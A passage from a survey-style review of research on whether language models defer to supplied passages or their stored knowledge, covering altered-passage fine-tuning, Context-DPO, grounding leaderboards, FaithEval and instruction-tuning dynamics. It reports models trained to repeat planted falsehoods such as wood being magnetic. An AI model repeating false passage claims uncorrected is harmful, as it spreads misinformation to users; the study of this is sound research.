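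That low starting point is some evidence against the hypothesis that ordinary question-answering data taught models to defer. Of the fine-tuning methods compared, only knowledge-aware fine-tuning consistently made models follow altered passages more than they had before any fine-tuning. Training on relevant passages alone did not consistently do this, although it made models follow altered passages more than noisy fine-tuning did.

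Most of the gain came from the altered passages, but cleaner data helped even without them. The table shows how often two models followed altered passages after training on four mixtures that contained none.

| Training data | PaLM (62 billion weights) | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | 15% | 37% |
| Own answer as the target for irrelevant passages, loose test of relevance | 20% | 51% |
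| The same, with a stricter test of relevance | 33% | 54% |
| The same, without the TriviaQA questions | 52% | 69% |

TriviaQA's passages came from a search system, and some mention the answer without supporting it. A developer can therefore greatly increase deference just by making sure that every passage labelled as relevant supports the answer, as in the experiments on retrieval quality.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned the false answers as facts. Without a passage, the largest PaLM gave the fake answer to 0.7% of the altered training questions, compared with 0.6% before training. The training had changed how the model used passages but had barely changed its stored facts.

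They wanted to correct a model by supplying new facts in the prompt, which takes less computation than retraining it. They recognized that some sources deserve less trust and proposed a longer ranking for future work, with stored knowledge below good sources and above poor ones, though someone would still have to tell the model which sources are poor.

### Two answers instead of one

An answer such as "Taiwan (from context)" shows its source, but not that the model would have answered "Germany" without the passage. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained T5 to give both answers, one from the passage and one from its weights. They used *Natural Questions* with four kinds of input: the gold passage, an altered copy, a random passage and no passage. The target for the passage answer was the original answer for the gold passage, the altered answer for the altered copy, and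 "unanswerable" for the other two. The target for the answer from the weights was always the original answer.

| Version of T5 (11 billion weights) | Passage answer correct, original passages | Passage answer correct, altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, gold passages only | 79.3% | 66.8% |
| One answer, all four inputs | 78.3% | 85.0% |
| Two answers, all four inputs | 78.1% | 84.9% |

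An answer counts as correct here if it matches the passage. Asking for a second answer barely reduced accuracy, so a model can learn to report an altered passage accurately without suppressing the knowledge it gained in training. When one passage named the actor Freddie Highmore as the first man on the moon, the model gave Highmore as the passage's answer and Neil Armstrong as its own.

The two answers were the same for 93.6% of the original passages and 18.5% of the altered ones. To separate them, the model needed training on both altered passages and random or empty ones. When trained without the random and empty passages, it repeated the altered answer as its own in 92.5% of cases. Training on altered passages also helped it recognize when a passage was useless. The full version called a random passage unanswerable 99.5% of the time, compared with only 35.6% for the version trained without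 altered passages.

The stored answer was less reliable, and was right 44.7% of the time when the model was given an altered passage and 31.1% with no passage, which suggests that the altered text gave the model hints. On questions whose answers did not also appear in the training data, the figures fell to 12.7% and 7.4%. Neeman and colleagues set the dataset's answer as the target whether or not T5 could already give it, so the model may have learned many of these "stored" answers during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues instead used the model's own earlier answer, which avoids this problem but preserves the model's mistakes.

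False claims sometimes carried over from one answer to the other. After reading that the neurologist Robert Remak founded psychoanalysis, the model gave his name in both answers. Even when the model keeps the answers separate, the user learns only that the two sources disagree and has to decide which to believe.

### Preferring the false answer

*DisentQA* rewards a model for giving the true answer alongside the passage's answer, but preference training can penalise the same behaviour. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and teaches the model to make that one more likely relative to the other.

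Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built pairs of preferred and rejected responses from altered passages about popular subjects, chosen so that models would have a firm memory of the true facts. One passage describes the footballer Bobby Moore as American and names Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, as president of the United States. The question is who is the head of state in the country where Moore holds citizenship. The preferred response reasons from the passage to Komšić, while the rejected one, which the paper calls "stubborn", reasons from the true facts to Charles III.

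Write x for the passage and question, y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one. Let π be the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the original model. The loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the original. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the Komšić response. The loss falls to 0.405. If training also halves the probability of the Charles III response, it falls to 0.223. The loss thus pays for making the true answer less likely as well as for making the false one more likely.

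For questions that depended on a single altered fact, the results were as follows.

| Model | Gave the altered answer | Gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% → 92.3% | 25.6% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% → 69.7% | 44.3% → 12.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% → 78.6% | 40.5% → 11.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% → 74.3% | 43.3% → 11.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised the share of altered answers by less than two percentage points. Bi and colleagues conclude that the model learns the behaviour from the comparison between responses. That may be too strong. Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues both got large effects from ordinary fine-tuning on altered passages, so the small effect Bi and colleagues found may come from their training settings.

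GPT-4o, which did not receive this training, gave the altered answer only 12.1% of the time. But the test counts a response as faithful only if it contains the altered answer, does not negate it and does not mention the true one. A model that reported the passage's claim about Moore and then corrected it would fail, just as a model that never read the passage would.

Bi and colleagues tested for side effects with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Scores changed by about two points at most. The researchers concluded that the training does not harm factual accuracy and urged developers to make it a standard part of alignment. But because TruthfulQA questions come with no passage, the results show that the models still had their knowledge, as Li and colleagues had found, and not whether they would still use it when given a false passage. The table suggests that they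 mostly would not.

Newer work has kept the same labels. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) supplies altered passages from SQuAD and TriviaQA for training and stores the false answer in a field named "faithful_answer". A developer could also use such data for reinforcement learning, giving a reward of one for the altered answer and zero for anything else. The model's average reward would then equal its context reliance, which training would push towards 100%.

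Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, leave the large model's weights alone. They fine-tune two small models, one to follow passages and one to follow its stored knowledge. At each step of an answer, the next token comes from

softmax[ D_L + α (D_P − D_N) ]

where D_L, D_P and D_N are the scores that the large model, the passage-following model and the memory-following model give to every possible token. A positive α moves the large model towards the passage, and a negative α moves it towards what it knows. Developers could set α low for poor sources and high for good ones, though this adjusts trust in a whole source and does nothing to catch a single bad passage within it.

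Their test uses passages that replace the correct answer with either a plausible one from the same category or an absurd one from a different category. On one set of questions that Qwen2.5-72B had answered correctly without a passage, it chose the passage's answer for 69.9% of the plausible substitutions and 23.7% of the absurd ones. Steering the model towards the passage raised these figures to 94.9% and 85.1%. The model had apparently been using plausibility to decide whether to accept the passage's answer, and steering mostly stopped it from doing so.

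The paper counts accepting the passage's claim as a success, worth between 3 and 7 points per question. A model earns more for accepting an absurd claim than a plausible one, more for accepting a long passage than a single sentence, and more when the subject is famous. Accepting a long, absurd passage about a famous subject therefore earns over twice as much as accepting a plausible sentence about an obscure one.

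### Grounding scores

Developers can also encourage deference by scoring answers for grounding, which doesn't require writing any false passages. An answer is grounded if the supplied source supports every claim in it, whether or not the source is true.

An early standard of this kind is "attributable to identified sources", which Rashkin and colleagues at Google proposed in 2021. Roughly, a statement meets it if a reader would agree that the statement is true according to the source. If the source is the altered passage, "The United States fought Taiwan" passes and "The United States fought Germany" fails. The standard makes a claim checkable, since a reader who knows the source can go and judge it, but it was never meant to measure whether the claim is true.

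In the early 2020s, OpenAI and DeepMind each trained a system using judgements about sources. OpenAI used people's preferences between answers to train WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, to search the web and cite what it found. DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), adds a verbatim quotation from a web page to each answer.

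People rated GopherCite's answers as "plausible" if they were reasonable replies to the question in conversation, and as "supported" if the accompanying quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Menick and colleagues fine-tuned the 280-billion-parameter Gopher model on answers that passed both tests. They then trained a reward model to predict the raters' preferences and used reinforcement learning to make Gopher produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

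Raters were instructed to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false, regardless of the quotation, a rule that most grounding scores lack. Almost any rater would reject a quotation about America's war with Taiwan, but a wrong date for an obscure treaty would probably pass, because few raters would know it was wrong and they did not have to check. Training on these ratings therefore discourages falsehoods that an ordinary person recognises, but rewards others if the quotation is convincing. WebGPT was also trained on human preferences, so it probably had the same weakness when a source was convincing but wrong.

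Raters judged 80% of GopherCite's answers to a selection of *Natural Questions* to be both plausible and supported. The figure rose to 90% when the system declined to answer the third of questions on which it was least confident. Menick and colleagues acknowledged the limits of these figures, writing that "not all claims supported by evidence are true" and that their system treated whatever pages the search engine supplied as reliable. On TruthfulQA, they found that it could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. Their proposed remedies included better judgement of sources and more careful qualification of answers.

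More recent scores come from a language model instead of a human rater. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduces Google's best-known one, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version. Each task has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents come from the web and cover fields such as finance, medicine and law.

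Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, decide separately whether each response is grounded. If even one informative claim lacks support in the prompt, the whole response counts as inaccurate. The judges also fail responses that are too vague to meet the request, because otherwise a model could score well by making almost no specific claims. The final score is the average of the two judges' scores.

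If the document contained a false figure, a response that repeated it would get full marks. A response that also gave the right figure from the model's own knowledge would probably fail, even if the rest of the response was perfect, because the instruction forbids outside knowledge and a model that adds a correction has disobeyed the user. If a developer trained a model on this score but left out the instruction, the model would learn to repeat false figures without correcting them even when nobody had asked it to rely only on the document.

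In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the grounding test with 74.2%, ahead of the newer Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. On the leaderboard's test of stored facts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2%. The published scores can't show whether the newer model's higher score for stored facts is connected to its staying within the documents slightly less often, because they don't record whether an unsupported claim was invented or was a true addition.

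The judges are also imperfect. On 320 human-rated responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human verdict on 75.9% and GPT-5 on 71.6%. A judge that passed every response would have agreed on about 79%. Cheng and colleagues chose these two models because they did better on a measure that weights grounded and ungrounded responses equally.

Another part of the same leaderboard tests questions about images. There, a response fails if it contradicts the image, the reference facts or common knowledge. The grounding test has no rule about common knowledge.

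The conflict between grounding and truth is clearest in tools that detect hallucinations, or claims that a model makes up. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) includes a judge's prompt under which an answer fails if it contradicts the supplied context or adds anything to it. Given the passage about Taiwan, this judge would have to fail "Germany" and pass "Taiwan".

### A test of obedience

The documents in FACTS Grounding are ordinary, so its scores seldom depend on how a model treats falsehoods. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tests this directly, with about 4,900 questions in three groups. In the first, the passage lacks the answer and the model should reply "unknown". In the second, two passages support different answers and the model should reply "conflict". In the third, which has about 1,000 questions, the passage contradicts common knowledge and the model should agree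 with the passage.

The third group starts from multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. A language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, for instance that wood is magnetic. A program then checked that the text contained the words of the wrong answer. The model being tested is prompted to answer "using only the information provided in the context".

Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these questions correctly. With the false passage, it gave the planted answer 47.5% of the time, while people who took a sample of the test gave it 95% of the time. Ming and colleagues call the difference a significant gap in faithfulness. A perfect score would require GPT-4o to agree with every false claim, including that wood is magnetic. Judged against the facts, the result is fairly good, because GPT-4o declined to endorse a false claim about half the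 time, even though it was told to use only the passage.

The people's high score shows that the planted answers were easy to find in the text, not that people believed them. They understood the task as an exercise, which is a reasonable way to read the prompt, and a model that always reads it that way deserves the credit it gets. But *aiXamine* (2025) includes *FaithEval* in a suite of safety and security tests and counts a model as correct if it follows the false premise. A developer who used the suite to choose between two models would lean towards the one that is easier to mislead.

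The results from the second group show that the better models of 2024 could report a disagreement when the prompt allowed it. The GPT-4 models recognised conflicting passages 89.4% of the time on average, though Microsoft's small Phi-3 models did so only 5.8% of the time. The instruction to watch for conflicts also lowered accuracy on ordinary passages, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. In *FaithEval*, however, "conflict" is a correct answer only when two passages disagree. A model that gave this answer because a passage contradicted its own knowledge would be marked wrong.

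### Do the reasons require obedience?

Researchers give three main reasons for training models to follow their passages: private documents, changing facts and a wish for fewer inventions.

The case for using altered passages is weakest for private documents. A model has no stored answer about a company's unpublished accounts to override, but it has to read carefully and detect when the document lacks the answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests this by pairing a passage that answers a question with a near-copy in which the key information is missing or vague. Developers could build such pairs for training from only true or invented material. However, the benchmark also includes altered passages from Bi and colleagues' dataset and treats them as sufficient grounds for an answer.

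When a fact changes, a model does need to defer to the text, since the new fact contradicts the old one. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, add that training a model to be more factual can make it overconfident in its own knowledge and less willing to accept a correction. But some facts change far more often than others. Suppose a report of an answer is 20 times as likely to appear if the answer is right as if it is wrong. If a report names a country's new president and the model had thought there was a 30% chance that this person held the office, the odds in favour become (0.3 / 0.7) × 20, or about 8.6, and the model should believe the report with 90% confidence. If a report says that America fought Taiwan in the First World War and the model had put the chance of that at one in 10,000, the same calculation gives a confidence of 0.2%.

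A source can thus justify deference on one question and not on another, even if it is equally reliable on both. Training that rewards the passage's answer in both cases treats the two questions alike. Models also seem to defer more readily where deference is less justified. *From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024) reports that a passage changes a model's answer more easily for fixed facts than for facts that change over time or are in dispute. Extra deference would therefore be most useful for changing facts, but altered-passage datasets contain many claims, such as who first walked on the moon, that no later news could revise.

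Medicine is a harder case, because new evidence sometimes overturns what doctors believed. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, together with the clinical trials that answer them. They replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The model could answer that the outcome was higher, lower or no different, or that it was uncertain.

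Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered questions about the implausible treatments much as they had about the real ones, and none refused. When the evidence was missing, they chose "uncertain" more often, so they had some ability to recognise an implausible treatment. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped only a little. With it, no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers rose by more than 13 percentage points when an implausible treatment replaced the real one. One model explained away a SIM card by describing it as a flat and possibly absorbable material.

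Following the trials makes sense for the made-up words, which could be names of new drugs, but not for mustard gas. The models treated the two cases alike. Mo and colleagues do not propose a general rule for how models should respond, but they suggest that a model should question improbable evidence as a doctor would. It can do so without ignoring the trials, by stating what they found and adding that the finding is hard to believe.

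Checking claims against a source is a good way to reduce inventions, which readers cannot easily tell from true additions. A model can avoid inventing claims and still point out an error in the source. But a typical grounding score gives the same mark to an invention and to a correction that the model clearly labels as its own. A judge could instead compare with the document only the claims that a response attributes to it, and check the rest for truth. Checking for truth is harder and more expensive because the judge needs a second source. To catch an obvious absurdity, though, GopherCite's raters needed only their own knowledge and an instruction to use it.

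## What instruction tuning does to reliance on passages

Knowledge-aware fine-tuning and Context-DPO deliberately train models to defer to a passage by rewarding the false answer in an altered one. Ordinary instruction tuning is not designed to teach deference. Its examples are requests to summarise, translate, calculate or explain, and any accompanying passage is usually true. If true passages are enough to teach deference, reliance on context should keep rising during this training. Some experiments have found a rise and others a fall, and one group found both in a single training run.

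### A rise and then a fall

Goyal and colleagues measured context reliance throughout tuning instead of only at the end. They took three base models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral) and tuned them on three general instruction collections (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) for up to two passes through the data. Every 50 training steps, they gave each model questions with false passages and recorded how often its replies contained the passage's answer.

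They built new tests because programs that swap names in existing passages, as in the work of Longpre and colleagues, often miss a mention and leave a text that contradicts itself. One test uses biographies of 500 real people, structured similarly so that a simple program can replace the details reliably. Another has 400 questions about world facts, with false passages written by ChatGPT. In one passage, a legendary Greek poet called Johannes Kepler wrote the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*. In another, an earthquake destroyed much of Kabul in 2030 and the Afghan government moved the capital to Herat. The answers appear at different points in the passages, because the test would be too easy if they were always near the beginning. A third test asks for altered versions of famous sayings, such as "Absence makes the heart grow fonder."

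As Llama 2 was trained on TULU, its reliance on context for the false world facts rose from 40% to almost 90% early in the run, then gradually declined. For the sayings, it rose from 40% to 70% before falling. An overall measure went from about 30% to 60% and back to around 35%. The other models and collections showed the same pattern, which Goyal and colleagues call context-parametric inversion. It also appeared when they updated all of a model's weights instead of training only a small set of added ones.

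The fall doesn't look like ordinary overfitting. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data, and the model's average score on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, science and reading comprehension kept improving long afterwards. The reading test was SQuAD, whose passages are true, so a developer who watched only these scores would not have noticed that the model was relying less on passages that contradicted what it had learned.

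Memorising the tested facts during instruction tuning does not explain the fall in context reliance. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mention a country or its capital. Goyal and colleagues removed them, retrained Llama 2 and tested it on false passages about capitals. Its context reliance still rose and then fell. Telling the model to answer "based on the input context only" also did not prevent the fall.

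A shortage of passages does not seem to fully explain the decline in context reliance. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples include input text, and the rest could be training the model to answer from memory. But context reliance still fell after its initial rise when the researchers kept only the examples with input text, and it also fell when they trained the model on SQuAD alone, in which every example has a passage.

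### Examples that need the passage

The explanation depends on a distinction between two kinds of example. Suppose a passage states that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument Emmy played. The model has no other information about Emmy, so it cannot answer without the passage. Goyal and colleagues call this kind of example context-critical. If the passage is about Einstein instead, the model may already know the answer.

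They identify such examples by removing the passage and computing the perplexity of the correct response, which measures how badly the model predicts it. For a question *q* and a response of *n* tokens y_1, …, y_n, this is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ_k log p(y_k | q, y_1, …, y_(k−1)) )

If the response is the single token "violin" and the model gives it a probability of 0.05 for Emmy and 0.8 for Einstein (invented figures), the perplexities are 20 and 1.25. A higher perplexity means the model needs the passage more.

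The formula also shows that a passage can become redundant partway through a response. During training, the model predicts each token with the correct earlier tokens in view. Suppose the request is to list the five leading goalscorers from a country named in the passage. Once the first player's name is in view, the model can infer the country and recall the other four from memory, so most of the response doesn't depend on the passage.

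To test the explanation, Goyal and colleagues removed the quarter of Alpaca's examples with the lowest perplexity and trained Llama 2 on the rest. Context reliance still rose, but it barely fell afterward. When they removed the corresponding quarter of SQuAD, it did not fall at all. Having less data is unlikely to be the reason, because reliance still fell with the passage-only version of Alpaca, which was much smaller. However, the model trained on the filtered Alpaca data did worse on the standard tests.

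Whether an example is context-critical depends on the model as well as the text. The question about Einstein's violin would be context-critical for a model that had learned nothing about Einstein. Developers therefore cannot label a dataset once and reuse the labels for every later model.

### Why the pressure reverses

Redundant examples are in the data from the start, so they must have little effect early in training and more later. Goyal and colleagues show how this can happen in a very small model, with one layer and one attention head. Its input has three tokens: a passage token *c*, a subject *s* and a relation *r*, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The score of a possible answer *a* is

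score(a) = α_c v_c(a) + α_s v_s(a) + α_r v_r(a)

Each α is the share of attention on that token, and the shares sum to one. Each *v* is the support the token gives to answer *a*. Stored knowledge enters through v_s, because a model that has memorised Thailand's capital gets support for "Bangkok" from the word "Thailand" alone.

In a context-critical example, only the passage token favours the right answer. In a redundant one, both tokens favour it, and at the start of tuning the subject does so more strongly. Let *p* be the probability the model gives to the right answer. Moving a small share of attention ε from the subject to the passage lowers the loss by roughly

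ε (1 − p) [v_c(a) − v_s(a)]

provided the move leaves the scores of the other answers alone. The bracket is positive for a context-critical example and negative for a redundant one, so the two kinds pull attention in opposite directions. The factor 1 − p makes an example pull harder the worse the model does on it.

The following figures are invented, with one example of each kind and a bracket of +1 or −1.

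| | Early in tuning | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Context-critical: probability of the right answer | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Context-critical: pull towards the passage | +0.90 | +0.05 |
| Redundant: probability of the right answer | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Redundant: pull towards the passage | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Net pull | +0.80 | −0.15 |

At first the model fails on the context-critical example, so that example dominates training and attention shifts to the passage. The model soon solves the context-critical example but does slightly worse on the redundant one, because it now pays less attention to the subject, the token that best supported the answer. The redundant example then has the larger error, so training shifts attention back to the subject.

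Goyal and colleagues prove that a model given a false passage favours the passage's answer more strongly after the first training step than before training or after the second step. The result holds for a suitable step size if the data contain at least as many context-critical examples as redundant ones and training changes only the attention.

Two further results bring the small model closer to real tuning. Adding examples of pure recall, with no passage, increases the pull towards the subject. If training can also change the *v* terms, the model starts to memorise the answers to context-critical examples, which makes those examples redundant too. This memorisation could help explain why real models rely less and less on context over hundreds of steps, although the proof covers only two steps.

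In Llama 2, the average attention to the passage also rose and then fell during tuning on Alpaca. Goyal and colleagues present this as consistent with the theory but make no causal claim, because information from the passage spreads to other tokens in a deep network, so attention to those tokens may still draw on the passage's content.

### Limits of adding altered passages

If redundant examples cause the fall, altered passages should prevent it. A training example whose passage gives Chiang Mai as Thailand's capital, with "Chiang Mai" as the label, penalises the model for answering "Bangkok" from memory. Goyal and colleagues tested this by adding altered passages that Longpre and colleagues had made from *Natural Questions*. The number they added was equal to 10% of Alpaca's examples.

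Context reliance improved notably on the altered biographies, which resemble the added data, but not on the famous sayings. The model's accuracy on SQuAD dropped from 76% to 62%. Goyal and colleagues suggest that this happened because the added examples discourage answers that agree with the facts, and SQuAD's passages and answers agree with them. For TULU, the added passages made up only 1% of the data. SQuAD accuracy hardly changed, but context reliance on the biographies barely improved and kept falling during training.

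The loss on SQuAD is surprising, because a model that had only learned to repeat its passage should do at least as well on true passages. The model may have learned something narrower, such as avoiding the answer it would have given without the passage. By contrast, Longpre and colleagues' T5 model improved on unaltered passages from NewsQA after similar training, so the side effects probably depend on the model and on the rest of the data.

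The researchers also tried training only the parts of the network that direct attention, to keep the model from memorising new facts. This raised context reliance on the false world facts but not on the biographies or the sayings, and it could lower scores on the standard tests.

### The same examples with and without passages

A second experiment seems to point the other way. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues tuned two copies of each of three base models on the same 29,000 requests and responses from the Self-RAG project. One copy of each model also received passages relevant to the responses. All the models went through the data three times. Each table cell gives accuracy after tuning without passages, then with them. For the conflicting passages, an answer counts as correct if it matches the false answer in the passage.

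| Base model | Conflicting passages | Average over 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% → 75.1% | 52.9% → 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% → 72.3% | 57.7% → 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% → 71.0% | 60.2% → 66.5% |

The increase on conflicting passages was larger than the average increase for every model, and it did not shrink in larger models. With a training method that needs fewer computing resources, it was 19 points for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and almost 18 for one with 32 billion. The training hardly affected general language ability. The two versions of Llama 3.1 averaged 68.2% and 68.4% on seven common tests.

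The two versions of Llama 3.1 also processed passages differently. Lee and colleagues recorded which part of the input received the most attention as each model generated each token of its answer. In the model tuned with passages, the passage received the most attention for 60.6% of tokens, compared with 23.6% in the model tuned without them, which attended mostly to what it had already written. The researchers also compared each model's internal states with and without a passage in the prompt, using a similarity score on which 1 means that the two states point in the same direction. Adding a passage changed processing much more in the model tuned with passages, which had an average score of 0.55, compared with 0.83 for the model tuned without them.

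The models tuned with passages did worse on questions that came without one. They may have stored less information during tuning, or lost information they had stored before. To investigate, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o write a false answer to each training request and a convincing, encyclopedia-style passage to support it. They then trained new models on the false answers, with and without these passages.

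Models trained without passages learned many of the false answers as facts. Those trained with passages learned fewer of them and kept more of their original knowledge. Li and colleagues similarly found that PaLM hardly ever repeated the fake answers from its training once the passages were removed. The results also fit the argument by Uzunoglu and colleagues that a model needs to store less when it is given passages. It learns fewer facts from its training, whether true or false.

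The effect depends heavily on whether developers compute the loss only on the response or also on the passage. They normally compute it only on the response, so the model learns to produce the answer and not the passage. Lee and colleagues tried both, with the results below for Llama 3.1 on conflicting passages.

| Tuning data | Loss on the response only | Loss on passage and response |
|---|---|---|
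| No passages | 60.7% | – |
| Passages in the user's request | 72.1% | 33.6% |
| Passages next to the matching sentences of the response | 72.3% | 47.0% |

A model that also had to predict its passages followed conflicting ones far less often than a model tuned without passages. Lee and colleagues suggest that such a model has to store the passages' contents in its weights to lower its loss. This fits the account by Goyal and colleagues, since a passage becomes redundant once the model has learned what it contains. The result also shows that including true passages in the data isn't enough to increase deference.

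Many products need a model that can both read passages and answer without them. Lee and colleagues varied the share of training examples with passages and found that about half gave the best balance between the two abilities. They got better results by using two models and sending each question to one or the other, depending on whether it came with a passage. This routing averaged 56.7% across tests with and without passages, compared with 55.6% for a single model trained on the mixture.

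Routing does not protect against false passages, because it sends a question with a false passage to the model more inclined to follow it. The experiments assume that passages are reliable, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way may amplify misinformation. They would rely on filtering passages before they reach the model.

### Chat markers and missed sentences

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, tested a simpler skill, finding a sentence in a long text. They hid a statement about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park among unrelated material, asked each model about it, and counted how many of the expected keywords appeared in the reply. They compared eight open base models with their developers' chat-tuned versions.

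Most of the tuned versions did worse than their base models, but mainly when the prompt contained the usual chat markers, which label one part of the text as the user's and another as the assistant's. In the case with the largest drop, the base model found every keyword, while the tuned version found 99.3% without the markers and 84.7% with them. Tuning therefore left the ability largely intact, but the model used it less when the text was marked as coming from a user.

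In all the models, the markers also reduced attention to the user's text. Forcing the attention back up helped only a little. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it raised the score from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without markers. It also slightly lowered the score on a test that requires arithmetic on facts from a passage. Reduced attention is at most part of why the markers lower scores.

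Like Goyal and colleagues, Wang and colleagues blame training examples that the model can answer without relying on the supplied text. They scored each response by the share of its tokens' attention that went to the user's side of the conversation, measured in the attention head where that share was highest. With a threshold of 0.6, only 10% of the requests in the ShareGPT collection counted as dependent on the user's text, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM.

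Their remedy keeps all the examples and adds a special token to the dependent ones. Users can then add the same token to a request when they want the model to concentrate on a passage. The token raised the SQuAD score in each of nine combinations of model and training data, by 0.2 to 2.9 points, but it sometimes made general answers worse. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on ShareGPT, the score for finding the hidden sentence rose from 34% to 70%, while a rating of general helpfulness fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10.

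The hidden sentence didn't contradict anything the models had learned, so this experiment measured how often they ignored a passage, not how often they deferred to a false one. The results are still relevant to deference because they show that a model's response can depend on who supplied a text as well as on its content. A test of context reliance that omits the chat markers may overstate how closely a chat model follows its users' passages.

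### Preference training and reinforcement learning

After instruction tuning, developers usually use preference training and then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens the successful attempts. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, followed four Llama and OLMo models through these stages. They tested which features of a passage predicted whether the model would give the answer in the passage, using a score that equals 0.5 when a feature doesn't help with the prediction.

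During instruction tuning, all four models became more likely to follow passages that shared words with the question, read fluently and were short. None of these features shows whether a passage is true. The effect of preference training depended on its data. It largely removed these tendencies in the smaller Llama model but strengthened the larger one's preference for passages that resembled the question. In the larger model's training pairs, the preferred and rejected responses differed more in such features, and the preferred ones were closer to the question's wording.

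One of their tests came from Goyal and colleagues, but the rise and fall did not clearly reappear. On the two sets of false passages, the smaller Llama model gave the passage's answer roughly 80% to 90% of the time throughout both stages. So instruction tuning doesn't always cause the inversion, and a model's rate of deference can stay about the same while the kinds of passage it follows change.

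Later training has improved models' use of information in the prompt in some cases and reduced it in others. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested the published stages of OLMo-2-7B on recalling information from the prompt. The base model failed 194 times out of 400, and the instruction-tuned version failed 58 times. Preference training and reinforcement learning then made little difference, with 49 and 48 failures. But in another OLMo model, 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks lowered recall on one version of the test from 59% to 51%. A separate classifier could still recover the information from the model's internal states about as well as before, so the model may have kept the information but used it less.

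Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, examined how reinforcement learning changes the balance between stored knowledge and evidence. They used a text game in which the best decision is known exactly. The player has to open a locked chest, and a key normally works 80% of the time. But some chests have a changed lock, which the key never opens and a hammer always does. If a share ν of the chests have changed locks, the probability that this chest is one of them after *k* failures with the key is

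π(k) = ν / [ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k]

For ν = 0.05, the probability π is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. If the player has one attempt left, the key succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is better once π exceeds 0.44. The player should therefore try the key twice before switching.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games in which the player switched to the hammer with probability π(k) after k failures. The models reproduced this habit closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. After reinforcement learning that rewarded getting past the obstacle, they chose it 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two. Reinforcement learning had made them rely more on their stored knowledge when the evidence was weak and less when it was strong.

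This worked only if the model already tried the hammer often enough. The training method compares a group of attempts at the same problem and strengthens those that did better than the group's average, so it has nothing to strengthen if every attempt fails. When the original games showed the hammer in at most one in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned to switch, and the small chance of choosing the hammer fell by a quarter to a half.

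A run had a 50% chance of learning to switch when about 35 groups were expected to contain a successful use of the hammer, and a 90% chance when about 80 were. With four to eight times the original training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had been too rare to learn before.

The evidence in this game is the player's own failure rather than a written claim, and the largest model has only 85 million parameters. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also measured single decisions in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and found that its later training made it switch more readily after a failure. However, it played whole games too poorly for them to train it further. If the result carries over to passages, reinforcement learning could increase or reduce deference depending on which answers earn the reward. Reinforcement learning would have trouble teaching a model to question passages if the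 model almost never questioned them already.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies by Goyal and colleagues and Lee and colleagues appear to conflict partly because they make different comparisons. Goyal and colleagues compare a model with itself at earlier points in training. Lee and colleagues compare two finished models, one tuned with passages and one without, and do not report how either changed during training. In the first study, Llama 2 rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to 35%, a gain of 5 points over the base model but a loss of 25 from the peak. The same run would also count as a gain of 15 points in a comparison like Lee and colleagues' if Llama 2 had ended at 20% when tuned without passages.

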